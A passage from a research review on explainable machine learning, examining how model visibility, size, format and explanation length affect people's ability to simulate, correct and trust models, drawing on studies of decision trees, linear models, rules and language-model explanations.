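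The average weight of advice ranged from 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model to 0.64 for both visible models. The planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again showed no significant difference (p = 0.21). However, the appendix to an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compares both visible models with both hidden ones, and in that comparison people gave the visible models' advice more weight (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, people had deviated slightly more from visible models (p = 0.02), so the effect of making a model visible seems to depend on the procedure. The number of features had no significant overall effect on how closely people followed the model in any of the three experiments.

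In another analysis added afterwards, the researchers found that people in the first two experiments followed the visible eight-feature model least and made their least accurate price estimates when shown it. The loss of accuracy was small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment and 3% in the second. In the third experiment, people gave this model as much weight as the visible two-feature one. That experiment didn't ask people to predict the model's estimate, so perhaps trying and failing to do so had put people off in the first two.

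### Correcting the model's mistakes

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers used this to choose two apartments that it would overprice. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for about $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1.2 million and the eight-feature model at $1.1 million. The other was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced at $1.5 million. The two-feature model would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000.

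The researchers suspected that a visible formula would help people notice the problem, but the hypothesis they registered for the first experiment allowed for an effect in either direction. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with visible models stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with hidden models (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). In the first experiment, the visible two-feature group valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price, while the other three groups averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million.

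For the two-bathroom apartment, whether the model was visible or hidden did not significantly affect how far people's estimates were from its prediction. But people with a visible model gave estimates further from the actual price than people with a hidden one, and people with no model were more accurate than those with one.

The small visible model was therefore the easiest for people to predict. It was about as useful as the hidden models for pricing an ordinary apartment, but worse for catching the three-bathroom mistake. A designer who tests only people's predictions of the model's output (forward simulation) would choose it and miss this drawback.

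In the third experiment, visible and hidden models no longer differed significantly on either odd apartment (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). The number of features did have a significant effect for the three-bathroom apartment, according to the appendix (p = 0.001). From the figures given, the average deviation differed by about $44,000 between two-feature and eight-feature models, but the table does not show which of them people corrected more, and the accompanying text discusses only visible against hidden models. The same comparison gave p = 0.29 in the first experiment and p = 0.045 in the second. The researchers judged that the number of features had no strong effect on correction and used only the two-feature model in their last experiment. Whether size affects how well people detect mistakes is therefore less settled than their summary suggests.

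### Was there too much to look at?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the difference between visible and hidden models disappeared in the third experiment. One is information overload, in which a screen full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment, so people miss the three bathrooms. This differs from the burden on memory that Lage and colleagues studied with cognitive chunks. The other reason is that people had already priced every apartment before any model appeared, so they may have looked at the layouts more carefully.

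The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could predict the model well had a high number in front of them. Those with hidden models often guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own initial estimate instead.

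The fourth experiment, with 800 new people, removed the guess at the model's prediction. Half the participants also saw a warning in red that the odd apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and that they should take this into account. The odd apartments were the three-bathroom one from before and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give these average estimates, in millions of dollars:

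| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Without the warning, people with the visible model again corrected less (p < 0.001 for both apartments). Nobody was guessing the model's prediction this time, so anchoring on a guess can't explain this. With the warning, the difference between visible and hidden models was no longer significant for either apartment. The researchers had planned all of these comparisons. By a rough calculation, the warning reduced the difference by more than chance can explain for the 726-square-foot apartment, but the reduction for the 350-square-foot one could be chance.

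The researchers take these results as support for information overload. The results show that people correct more when something makes them notice the layout, but they are weaker evidence that too much information stopped them noticing. The warning also lowered the estimates of people with the hidden model, who had no weights to distract them, and the visible model had only two weights and a constant, which is little information to take in. People who read that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may instead have believed it, and so found the high price reasonable. Overload should also do more harm with eight visible weights than with two, yet in the first two experiments the visible two-feature group stayed closest to the inflated price. Anchoring might explain that. Repeating the fourth experiment with the eight-feature model would help to separate these explanations.

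The researchers suggest that designers warn people about unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the model's weights until someone asks for them. Of these suggestions, the researchers directly tested only the warning.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) offers more direct evidence of overload. Participants predicted the moves of a game-playing system that had learned by trial and error. Some saw two kinds of explanation together: maps of what influenced the system and bars showing its expected rewards. At three decision points, this group made the least accurate predictions and a control group made the most accurate. At one of these points, a participant in the control group correctly guessed that the system would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine several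 factors. At every decision point, seeing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The accuracy result covers only three decision points, so it shows that more explanation can hurt prediction, but not that it usually does.

### Agreeing more or judging better

Later studies of reliance have tended to vary the kind of explanation rather than the number of features, but they still help show whether extra information makes people better at judging a model or just more willing to agree with it.

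*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a system that combines several types of input. One group saw only the overall advice, and others also saw separate advice for each input type, explanations, or both. People followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in 61.8% of decisions when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw both additions. But people with more information were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They followed the system more often, which raised this share because about two-thirds of overrides across all groups were of correct advice. Following a less accurate system more often could have lowered it.

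In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), adding examples to feature-based explanations made people rely more on correct advice, but it also made them worse at relying on themselves when the advice was wrong. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.3% to 32.9%.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of explanation can do well on one task and badly on another. They measured how often people agreed with an AI system's correct answers and how often people replaced its wrong answers with the right one. On visual puzzles, people who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of correct answers but fixed 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw the system's probability for each option agreed with 75.8% and fixed 37.5%.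 With 20 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant.

On logic questions from a law school admission test, people did best on both measures when they read written explanations from a language model. They followed good advice 89.2% of the time and caught mistakes 47.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the system's answer. The two can therefore improve together, perhaps because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question. The evidence on catching mistakes is a little uncertain because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same statistical test result for it as for overall accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying error.

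## Does the work a reader must do predict difficulty better than length?

A decision tree can demand much more work for one input than for another, even though its size stays the same. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tree with two numerical inputs, a and b. If a is −80 and b is 200, running the tree takes five questions and a total of 17 operations (comparisons and arithmetic steps). If a is −64 and b is 115, it takes ten questions and 32 operations. The paper proposes this operation count as a measure of the reader's work.

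### From questions to operations

At each question in a tree, a computer looks up an input value, checks whether it has reached a final answer, and compares the value with a threshold. Slack and colleagues count the look-up as arithmetic and the other two steps as comparisons, so each question takes three operations. The final answer takes two more, a look-up and a check. A path with $d$ questions therefore takes $3d + 2$ operations, or 17 for five questions and 32 for ten.

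The researchers also counted operations for logistic regression and neural networks. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. A neural network sends the inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes the result on. In both, every input goes through the same steps, so the operation count is fixed for a given model, whereas in the tree it depends on the input.

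To test the measure, the researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two, three or five features. The tree appeared as a diagram. The other two models came as fill-in worksheets on which participants multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results. The network's worksheet repeated these steps for every unit, seven times in the paper's two-feature example.

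Participants first worked out the model's output for one input, a task called forward simulation. They then saw a slightly altered input next to their earlier working and gave the new output, this time without blanks for redoing the sums. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, which the researchers balanced so that someone guessing would get half right.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
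|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Altered input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Only the result for neural networks on altered inputs was no better than chance, but the other network result is also weak. If one person in five could run the network and everyone else guessed, 60% of the answers would be right.

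Response time rose with the operation count, most clearly on the original inputs, and some people spent more than 30 minutes on a network. This is unsurprising, because the worksheets made people carry out the operations one by one. The altered inputs are more informative, because running a logistic regression or a network on them takes as many operations as on the originals, but participants answered much faster. They must have skipped most of the work, perhaps by judging whether the change was large enough to matter, so the operation count measures the work of a procedure that readers don't have to follow.

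The abstract reports that accuracy fell as operations increased, but in the results section the trend was clear only for trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of operation counts within each of the other two model types may have been too small to show an effect, or that some participants didn't understand the worksheets. Comparing the model types with each other doesn't settle the matter, because the counts for logistic regression and for networks did not overlap, so any difference could come from the type of model. The networks needed several times as much arithmetic as logistic regression, but accuracy on the original inputs was only four percentage points lower, a difference that was not significant after a correction for 28 tests.

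Even the trend for trees is hard to interpret. The researchers pooled trees trained on four datasets, and operation counts rose with the number of features. The trees with longer paths were probably also larger overall, so readers might have struggled with the size of the diagram. Separating the effect of path length from that of tree size requires trees of the same size with answers at different depths.

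### Path length against total size

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested whether the work a reader must do predicts difficulty better than length. They drew 11 trees, each with 3 to 11 leaves (final answers), that sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and insect. They chose animals because everyone knows the basic facts about them. For each question, they recorded how far down the tree a reader has to go to answer it, which they called the question depth.

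The survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, who were data-mining experts, computing students and other IT specialists. Of these, 52 answered every question. Besides forward simulation and verification, respondents had to say which facts about an animal would need to change for the tree to put it in a different class, and to spot unusual members of a class, such as a bird that can't fly.

In forward simulation, the researchers compared questions at different depths while holding the number of leaves and the number of branches per question fixed. Greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed people, but less consistently and only on nontrivial questions. The difference between the effects of depth and leaves was smaller in verification and in the search for unusual animals, where respondents had to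 look at more of the tree. Ranking depth above leaves is based on how often each effect reached significance, not on the seconds added per level or per leaf, so it has the same problem with units as the ranking of lines and chunks in decision sets.

Respondents got 97.6% of the forward simulation questions right, which left almost no room for depth to affect accuracy. In the harder tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but not significantly.

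When respondents instead rated how hard whole trees were to comprehend, the number of leaves was the best predictor. Across the 11 trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with tree depth. Someone rating a whole tree isn't classifying a particular animal, so they have to consider all of it. These results give some experimental support to Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the size of the part used for one prediction, since path length predicts how long a single case takes and total size predicts how people judge the whole tree.

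Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that combines the two:

$$c_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l d_l$$

Here $d_l$ is the depth of leaf $l$, $n$ is the number of leaves, and the designer chooses the weight $w_l$. If each weight is the share of cases that end at that leaf, $c_1$ is the average number of questions per case. Suppose that 10% of the bank's applicants have a past default, 20% have a low income and 50% have too much debt, independently of one another. Asking about default, then income, then debt takes 2.62 questions on average (1 + 0.9 + 0.72). Asking in the reverse order takes 1.9 (1 + 0.5 + 0.4). Both trees have seven nodes and a depth of three, and they give the same decisions, but the reordered one needs over a quarter fewer questions on average.

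With equal weights, $c_1$ correlated with the ratings at only 0.74, well below the correlation for the number of leaves. The ratings were about whole trees, so this result doesn't count against $c_1$ as a measure of work on single cases. The researchers did not test whether a tree reordered in this way is faster to use.

### The best measure changed between datasets

A designer also has to choose whether to measure a decision tree's size by its nodes, path lengths or features. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used readers' response times to choose. They trained 500 decision trees on each of several datasets, kept only those above a set accuracy, and compared four size measures: the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features used anywhere in the tree. The best tree on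 one measure sometimes ranked very poorly on another, so a designer who penalized the wrong measure could choose a tree very different from the one readers would find easiest.

For two datasets, the researchers then used an algorithm to search for the tree that people could simulate fastest. In each of ten rounds, readers worked out the outputs of one tree, and the algorithm used their response times to estimate which of the remaining trees they might simulate faster. The algorithm had no access to any of the four size measures. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for data about whether mushrooms are poisonous, and at a tree with the fewest features for census data about who earns more than $50,000 a year.

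The screen may partly explain the census result. It listed an input's values only for the features in the tree, so a tree with fewer features also gave readers a shorter list to search. In an operation count, every look-up is one step, however long the list is.

The study was small. Its readers were machine learning researchers, and the search with people ran once per dataset. A pilot on Mechanical Turk had produced response times too variable to be worth the cost. Practice can't explain much of the improvement, because one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. But a single search could have ended at a different tree by luck, and the researchers who ran the study describe the results as trends.

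*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports a related problem with tree depth, using AI agents as readers. The study used language models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden yes-or-no rules about buying cars. The agents had to infer each rule from ten decisions, sometimes with extra information about the model's internal workings. Two of the rules were trees of depth three, but one was much easier to infer. Several of its questions made no difference, so the answer depended only on whether the car was used, and every method recovered the rule perfectly. The other rule depended on brand, number of seats and price, and the recovered rules predicted only 63% of new decisions correctly on average.

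Across 80 such models, rules that a single feature could nearly reproduce were easier to recover than others of the same depth. The agents were inferring rules they couldn't see, which is a different task from reading them. Someone reading the used-car tree would still have to follow its pointless questions, unless they noticed that both branches led to the same answer.

### The same content in a table, a tree or a list

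Changing the format can make an explanation easier to use without removing anything from it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules on accuracy, response time and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

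Decision tables did best. They were single-hit, meaning that every possible case matched exactly one entry. Such a table for the bank's policy could have four entries, one for each path to a final answer in the tree. An applicant who satisfies two of the refusal rules would match only one entry, and the reader could stop there. Piltaver and colleagues also cite the study's results as consistent with their conclusion that smaller models are easier to comprehend, so the advantage of tables doesn't mean that size had no effect.

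In their survey, Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally comprehensible. Respondents favoured a diagram over a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31 points, a tree with four leaves over one with ten by 1.92, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54. They therefore valued drawing the tree as a diagram more than removing six leaves. They valued arranging its branches in a regular order much less, at 0.56. In tests of performance, people took longer and made more errors when checking a negated statement against a tree than when checking a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than depth, number of leaves or branching. Booth and colleagues had also found that negation makes logical explanations harder.

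### How people use weights and rules

None of these studies recorded what readers were doing, but in *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted a neural network's outputs. The students used a simplified copy of the network, either a decision tree or the weights of a linear model. The cases were wines and mushrooms, each with six attributes, and the network sorted them into two types.

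Some students with weights multiplied them by the values, ignored the small contributions and estimated whether the total was positive. Others hardly used the numbers. They remembered which attributes indicated which type, and roughly how strongly, then checked whether those attributes were high or low. Students with a tree followed it from the top, comparing one value at a time with a threshold.

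Some students given weights worked backwards to change the network's output. One needed to lower a mushroom's score by 290, divided that by a weight of 90, and decided to reduce the height by 4. Others made the adjustment by feel. Students given a tree moved a value across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path. Students given either format sometimes just repeated a change they had made before. The researchers group these approaches into seven strategies, which require very different amounts of work even when the explanation is the same.

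They then ran a larger study in which 340 people each completed 40 forward and 40 counterfactual simulation trials. (The paper reports 27,600 trials in total, slightly more than these numbers imply.) One group saw rules, another saw weights, and a third saw a mixture. In some trials the explanation was on the screen, and in others participants had to rely on memory.

Participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines when they could see the rules, but only 63.9% for both from memory. People given weights did about equally well whether they could see them or had to remember them. Each step in a path through a tree depends on the one before, so a reader has to recall an attribute, its threshold, and which question comes next, and one mistake can end the attempt. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. Weights don't depend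 on each other in this way, and someone who forgets the exact numbers can still remember which attributes count in favour.

Another possible explanation for the lack of a difference for weights is that people ignored the weights even when they could see them, and learned from the feedback after each trial. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that never saw an explanation. This is quite plausible for mushrooms, because people with the weights in view got only 65.6% right.

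The better format depended on the dataset. When people could see the explanation, rules beat weights for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). For wines, weights beat rules when people worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%) and when they tried to change the output (43.6% against 26.8%). Rawshan and colleagues point out that relationships are closer to linear in the wine data, which suits weights, than in the mushroom data, which suits thresholds. But they chose the test cases so that either explanation, followed exactly, would give the network's output 90% of the time, so the difference must come from how well people applied each format, not from how well it matched the network on those cases. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, so its smaller size could explain part of its advantage.

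Deliberate changes in size made no significant difference. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the linear models had three or six non-zero weights. Going from three weights to six doubles the number of multiplications, but size affected accuracy too little for the researchers to keep it in their analysis. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that extra visible weights made a model much harder to predict, but their participants had to estimate a price. In this study, people only had to choose between two types, which a reader can often do while ignoring the smaller weights.

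### Trading accuracy against time

Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of such a reader, called CoXAM. It assumes that people pick the strategy with the highest value:

$$V(s) = U(s) - \gamma\, T(s)$$

In forward simulation, the value of a strategy $s$ is $U(s) - \gamma T(s)$, where $U(s)$ is the probability that it gives the right answer, $T(s)$ is the expected time in seconds, and $\gamma$ is how much the reader minds spending a second. Suppose careful arithmetic is right 80% of the time and takes ten seconds, while a quick impression is right 76% of the time and takes five. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the arithmetic is worth 0.70 and the impression 0.71, so the reader relies on the impression. A more patient reader, with a $\gamma$ of 0.005, does the arithmetic, which is worth 0.75 compared with 0.735 for the impression.

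CoXAM's time estimate allows one second for each item read and two for each explicit calculation, based on earlier research. In forward simulation, it adds time for deciding, which is longer when the evidence is close. A value just above a threshold is harder to judge than one far above it, though both need a single comparison. CoXAM also simulates memory. Facts a reader has used often or recently are easier to retrieve, and those that are too weak are lost.

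In the simulations, more work did not reliably produce better answers. For wines, approximate arithmetic was right 48.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the rougher strategy of using remembered directions was right 73.3% of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7% compared with 52.8%. When both formats were available for wines, the simulated readers chose to follow the tree because it took an estimated 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for remembered directions, which were slightly more accurate.

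Simulated readers made these choices. The researchers fitted three settings to each participant's 40 forward trials, and the simulated accuracies typically differed from the human ones by 1.8 percentage points across 12 conditions. Because they fitted and checked CoXAM on the same answers, this shows that the trade-off can describe what people did, but it is weaker evidence that CoXAM would predict new readers. The researchers did not try to match real response times, so the two-second difference between the strategies is only an estimate.

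### Is operation count only a finer measure of size?

For decision trees, the operation count adds no information to path length. It is calculated from path length with the formula $3d + 2$, so the two measures always put inputs in the same order. For logistic regression and neural networks of the kind that Slack and colleagues tested, the count depends only on the number of weights and units, so it is another measure of total size. Counting only the parts that a question requires is more useful. Question depth does this for trees without counting operations, and the same idea would explain why chunks that readers of decision sets had to use slowed them more than lines they could skip.

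The gap between a model's length and the work needed to follow it is wider when the model repeats steps. A three-line procedure that runs a thousand times is short to read but impractical to carry out by hand, and some versions of the theory of description length count running time separately. None of these experiments included such a model.

An operation count would be most valuable for comparing different kinds of model, such as a tree and a linear model, which have no parts in common to count. For that purpose, each kind of operation needs its own weight, because a plain count treats checking whether a box in a diagram is a final answer the same as multiplying −218 by 0.2. A path of ten questions takes 32 operations, most of them look-ups and checks that a person barely notices, while 32 multiplications would exhaust most people's patience. CoXAM's allowance of one second per item read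 and two per calculation is a start, but nobody has yet shown that weighted counts predict response times across model types. Slack and colleagues could not do so because only their largest networks exceeded about 100 operations. People consistently failed on those, and without a tree or linear model of similar length for comparison, the study could not show whether the number of operations or the network itself caused the failures.

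## Do people prefer short explanations, and does preference track understanding?

Timing and testing readers takes effort, so many researchers instead ask people which of two explanations they prefer, or how well they think they understand one. People don't consistently favour short explanations in these studies. When diagnosing an imaginary disease, they strongly prefer one cause to two, but when judging rules or written explanations, they often find longer ones more convincing. Readers may find an explanation convincing without understanding more. In one set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

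### One cause or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to pick the most satisfying explanation for an alien's symptoms. In one scenario, the alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, so Tritchet's syndrome is a simpler explanation than Morad's disease plus a Humel infection. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome.

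That may be a sensible guess about probability rather than a taste for simplicity, since having one rare disease is usually more likely than having two. In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of 750 aliens had each disease. The numbers differed across eight groups. Students in the most extreme group learned that 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both (610 × 620 / 750), which makes the two-disease explanation about ten times as likely. Even so, 39% of this group chose the single disease.

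Across all the groups, the two-disease explanation had to be about four times as likely as the simpler, one-disease explanation (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) before students chose each equally often. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the totals, and the ratio fell to about two to one. The students' choices also seem to have affected what they remembered. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, students who had still chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

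The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. When the odds favoured two diseases by three to two, 61% had chosen the single disease in the second experiment, but only 17% did so after reading that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. People seem to rely on simplicity when they can't easily work out the probabilities.

This gives limited support to penalties on rules or terms. Lombrozo's students were guessing at an unknown cause, whereas someone reading the bank's approval rule already has the model in front of them. She also counted causes, not words or conditions. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the arrangement of the causes matters too. Participants strongly preferred one cause to two when the causes explained two separate effects, as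 in Treda's case. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. The approval rule resembles the case with the modest preference, because its three conditions jointly lead to one decision.

### Complicated events, complicated explanations

Outside the laboratory, people often prefer explanations with more causes. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues studied explanations of why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) reports that participants preferred an explanation that combined several reasons to explanations that gave only some of them. The combined explanation can't be more probable than any of its parts, but it can account for more of what happened.

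Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They tested this in four studies with participants from Mechanical Turk. In the first, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year. The simple description of an event gave one detail, such as a place in a national ranking, and the complex description gave three. On a nine-point complexity scale, people expected a satisfying explanation to rate 5.59 for the complex descriptions and 4.95 for the simple ones. Lim and Oppenheimer also write that Lombrozo's students changed their preference only at ten to one, but that was the most extreme ratio she tested, and she estimated that the even split was nearer four to one.

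In the second study, 201 people wrote their own explanations. They used 30.9 words on average for complex events and 26.4 for simple ones, but gave nearly the same number of causes (1.29 and 1.26). A longer description might have prompted people to expect or write a longer explanation, so the last study, with 253 people, kept the number of details at two. People expected more complex explanations when one detail was good news and the other was bad (5.67) than when both were good or both were bad (5.15).

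The third study is the most relevant here because its 523 participants rated their satisfaction with actual explanations. For each extra point of complexity, as judged by independent raters on a ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 points for simple ones. People preferred more complex explanations even for simple events, though less strongly. This falls short of strict matching, in which people would prefer simple explanations for simple events. Participants in the second study wrote the explanations, and the ones that seemed more complex may also have been better in other ways, for instance because their writers took more care.

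Counting causes would have missed most of this variation, because the explanations that raters found more complex described causes in more depth rather than listing more of them. The ratings closely tracked word count (a correlation of 0.87). Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, suggest why people sometimes prefer simple explanations and sometimes complex ones. Simple explanations are generally more probable before anyone looks at the evidence, but they often fit the evidence less well. A complex explanation can account for little extra about an alien with two symptoms, but more about a university's good year.

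### Why a longer rule can look more plausible

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested these preferences on the output of rule-learning algorithms. They distinguish a model's comprehensibility, which depends on how accurately people apply it, from its plausibility, which depends on how readily people accept it. Their experiments measured only plausibility, using 2,958 judgements from 390 people on a crowdsourcing website.

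To test rule length, the researchers showed participants a short and a long rule with the same conclusion. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible based on its odour, and the long one used its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers mostly chose pairs in which both rules applied to about as many cases and were right about equally often. The table gives Kendall's tau, a correlation from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that people favoured longer rules. The last column comes from a follow-up that screened out people who misunderstood the word "and".

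| Topic of the rules | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation with length | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People never clearly preferred shorter rules. The preference for longer ones was significant for mushrooms and cities, but the mushroom result depends on only ten pairs. In the example above, the two rules also mention different features, so participants may have been comparing smell with appearance rather than one condition with four.

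Fürnkranz and colleagues propose several biases that could favour longer rules. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of people chose it. The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda. A longer rule might likewise seem more plausible because it sounds more like a description of a poisonous mushroom.

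The comparison with Linda is loose, though. Adding a condition to a rule makes it apply to fewer cases, but it can make the rule right more often in those cases. Participants didn't know how accurate the rules were, so they could reasonably have seen four conditions as a more careful check than one.

Another possible cause is a misreading of "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means both groups, not just the people who belong to both. A reader who takes a rule this way will think that each added condition makes the rule cover more cases. The follow-up admitted only people who could spot a rule whose conditions excluded each other. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. However, the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained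 may have been more careful in general, so a correct reading of "and" may not be the only reason for the change.

In a third experiment, people saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). People preferred rules with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24). The number of films made no significant difference, even though a percentage based on 995 films is far more reliable than one based on 55. Longer rules tend to have higher percentages and cover fewer cases, so people who ignore sample size will tend to favour them.

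A longer rule can also be more informative. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an elephant. Its trunk is enough to tell it from other animals, but adding that it is large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears, gives a much better idea of what an elephant is. In a 1993 study they summarize, doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute.

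### When people rate understandability directly

Finding an explanation plausible is different from understanding it, but people don't consistently prefer small models when asked about understanding either. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had 100 students compare pairs of decision trees and rule sets and say which was more understandable. The students favoured larger models for data about labour agreements and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the students knew more about labour agreements, so the extra steps and attributes helped them follow the decision. With only two datasets, other differences between them could also explain the result.

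In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of a neural network's credit decisions. The explanations mentioned one, two or three features. Participants rated the one-feature explanations understandable in fewer than 75% of responses, compared with over 80% for two features and slightly fewer for three. The share of responses rating the detail sufficient rose with each added feature, from about 35% to 50% to 60%.

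The researchers call two features a "sweet spot" for understandability, but this is an average, and the trend depended on the type of explanation. Plain explanations, which listed the features behind a decision, seemed more understandable with each added feature. Counterfactual explanations, which described a change that would reverse the decision, got similar ratings at every length. Counterfactuals with an added "even if" clause seemed less understandable as they grew. The percentages are also slightly inconsistent, because no group scores much above 75% when the researchers separate the results by type of explanation. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact figures. Participants didn't have to predict credit decisions, so the study doesn't show whether the second feature helped them understand the network or just made the explanation feel less abrupt.

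### Length as a persuasive cue

A short written explanation can make people more willing to accept advice, but a longer one may not increase acceptance further. *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) measured how often people accepted an AI system's route recommendations and how much they trusted the system. In the first experiment, explanations of 100 and 300 Japanese characters both increased acceptance and trust compared with no explanation, and the two lengths did not differ significantly. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ between 100, 300 and 1,000. Length had no effect on trust ratings.

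The researchers conclude that acceptance stops rising at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. The choice of route had no correct answer, so higher acceptance could mean that the explanations helped people or only persuaded them.

Researchers can separate the two by asking questions with correct answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple choice, on school and professional subjects, and others were trivia. In the main test of length, 179 participants each judged 40 answers. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave the answer and how sure the model supposedly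 was, but no reasons.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and most confident when the explanations were long. To see whether the extra confidence was justified, the researchers calculated how often a participant gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this score as if it had one. The reasons made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

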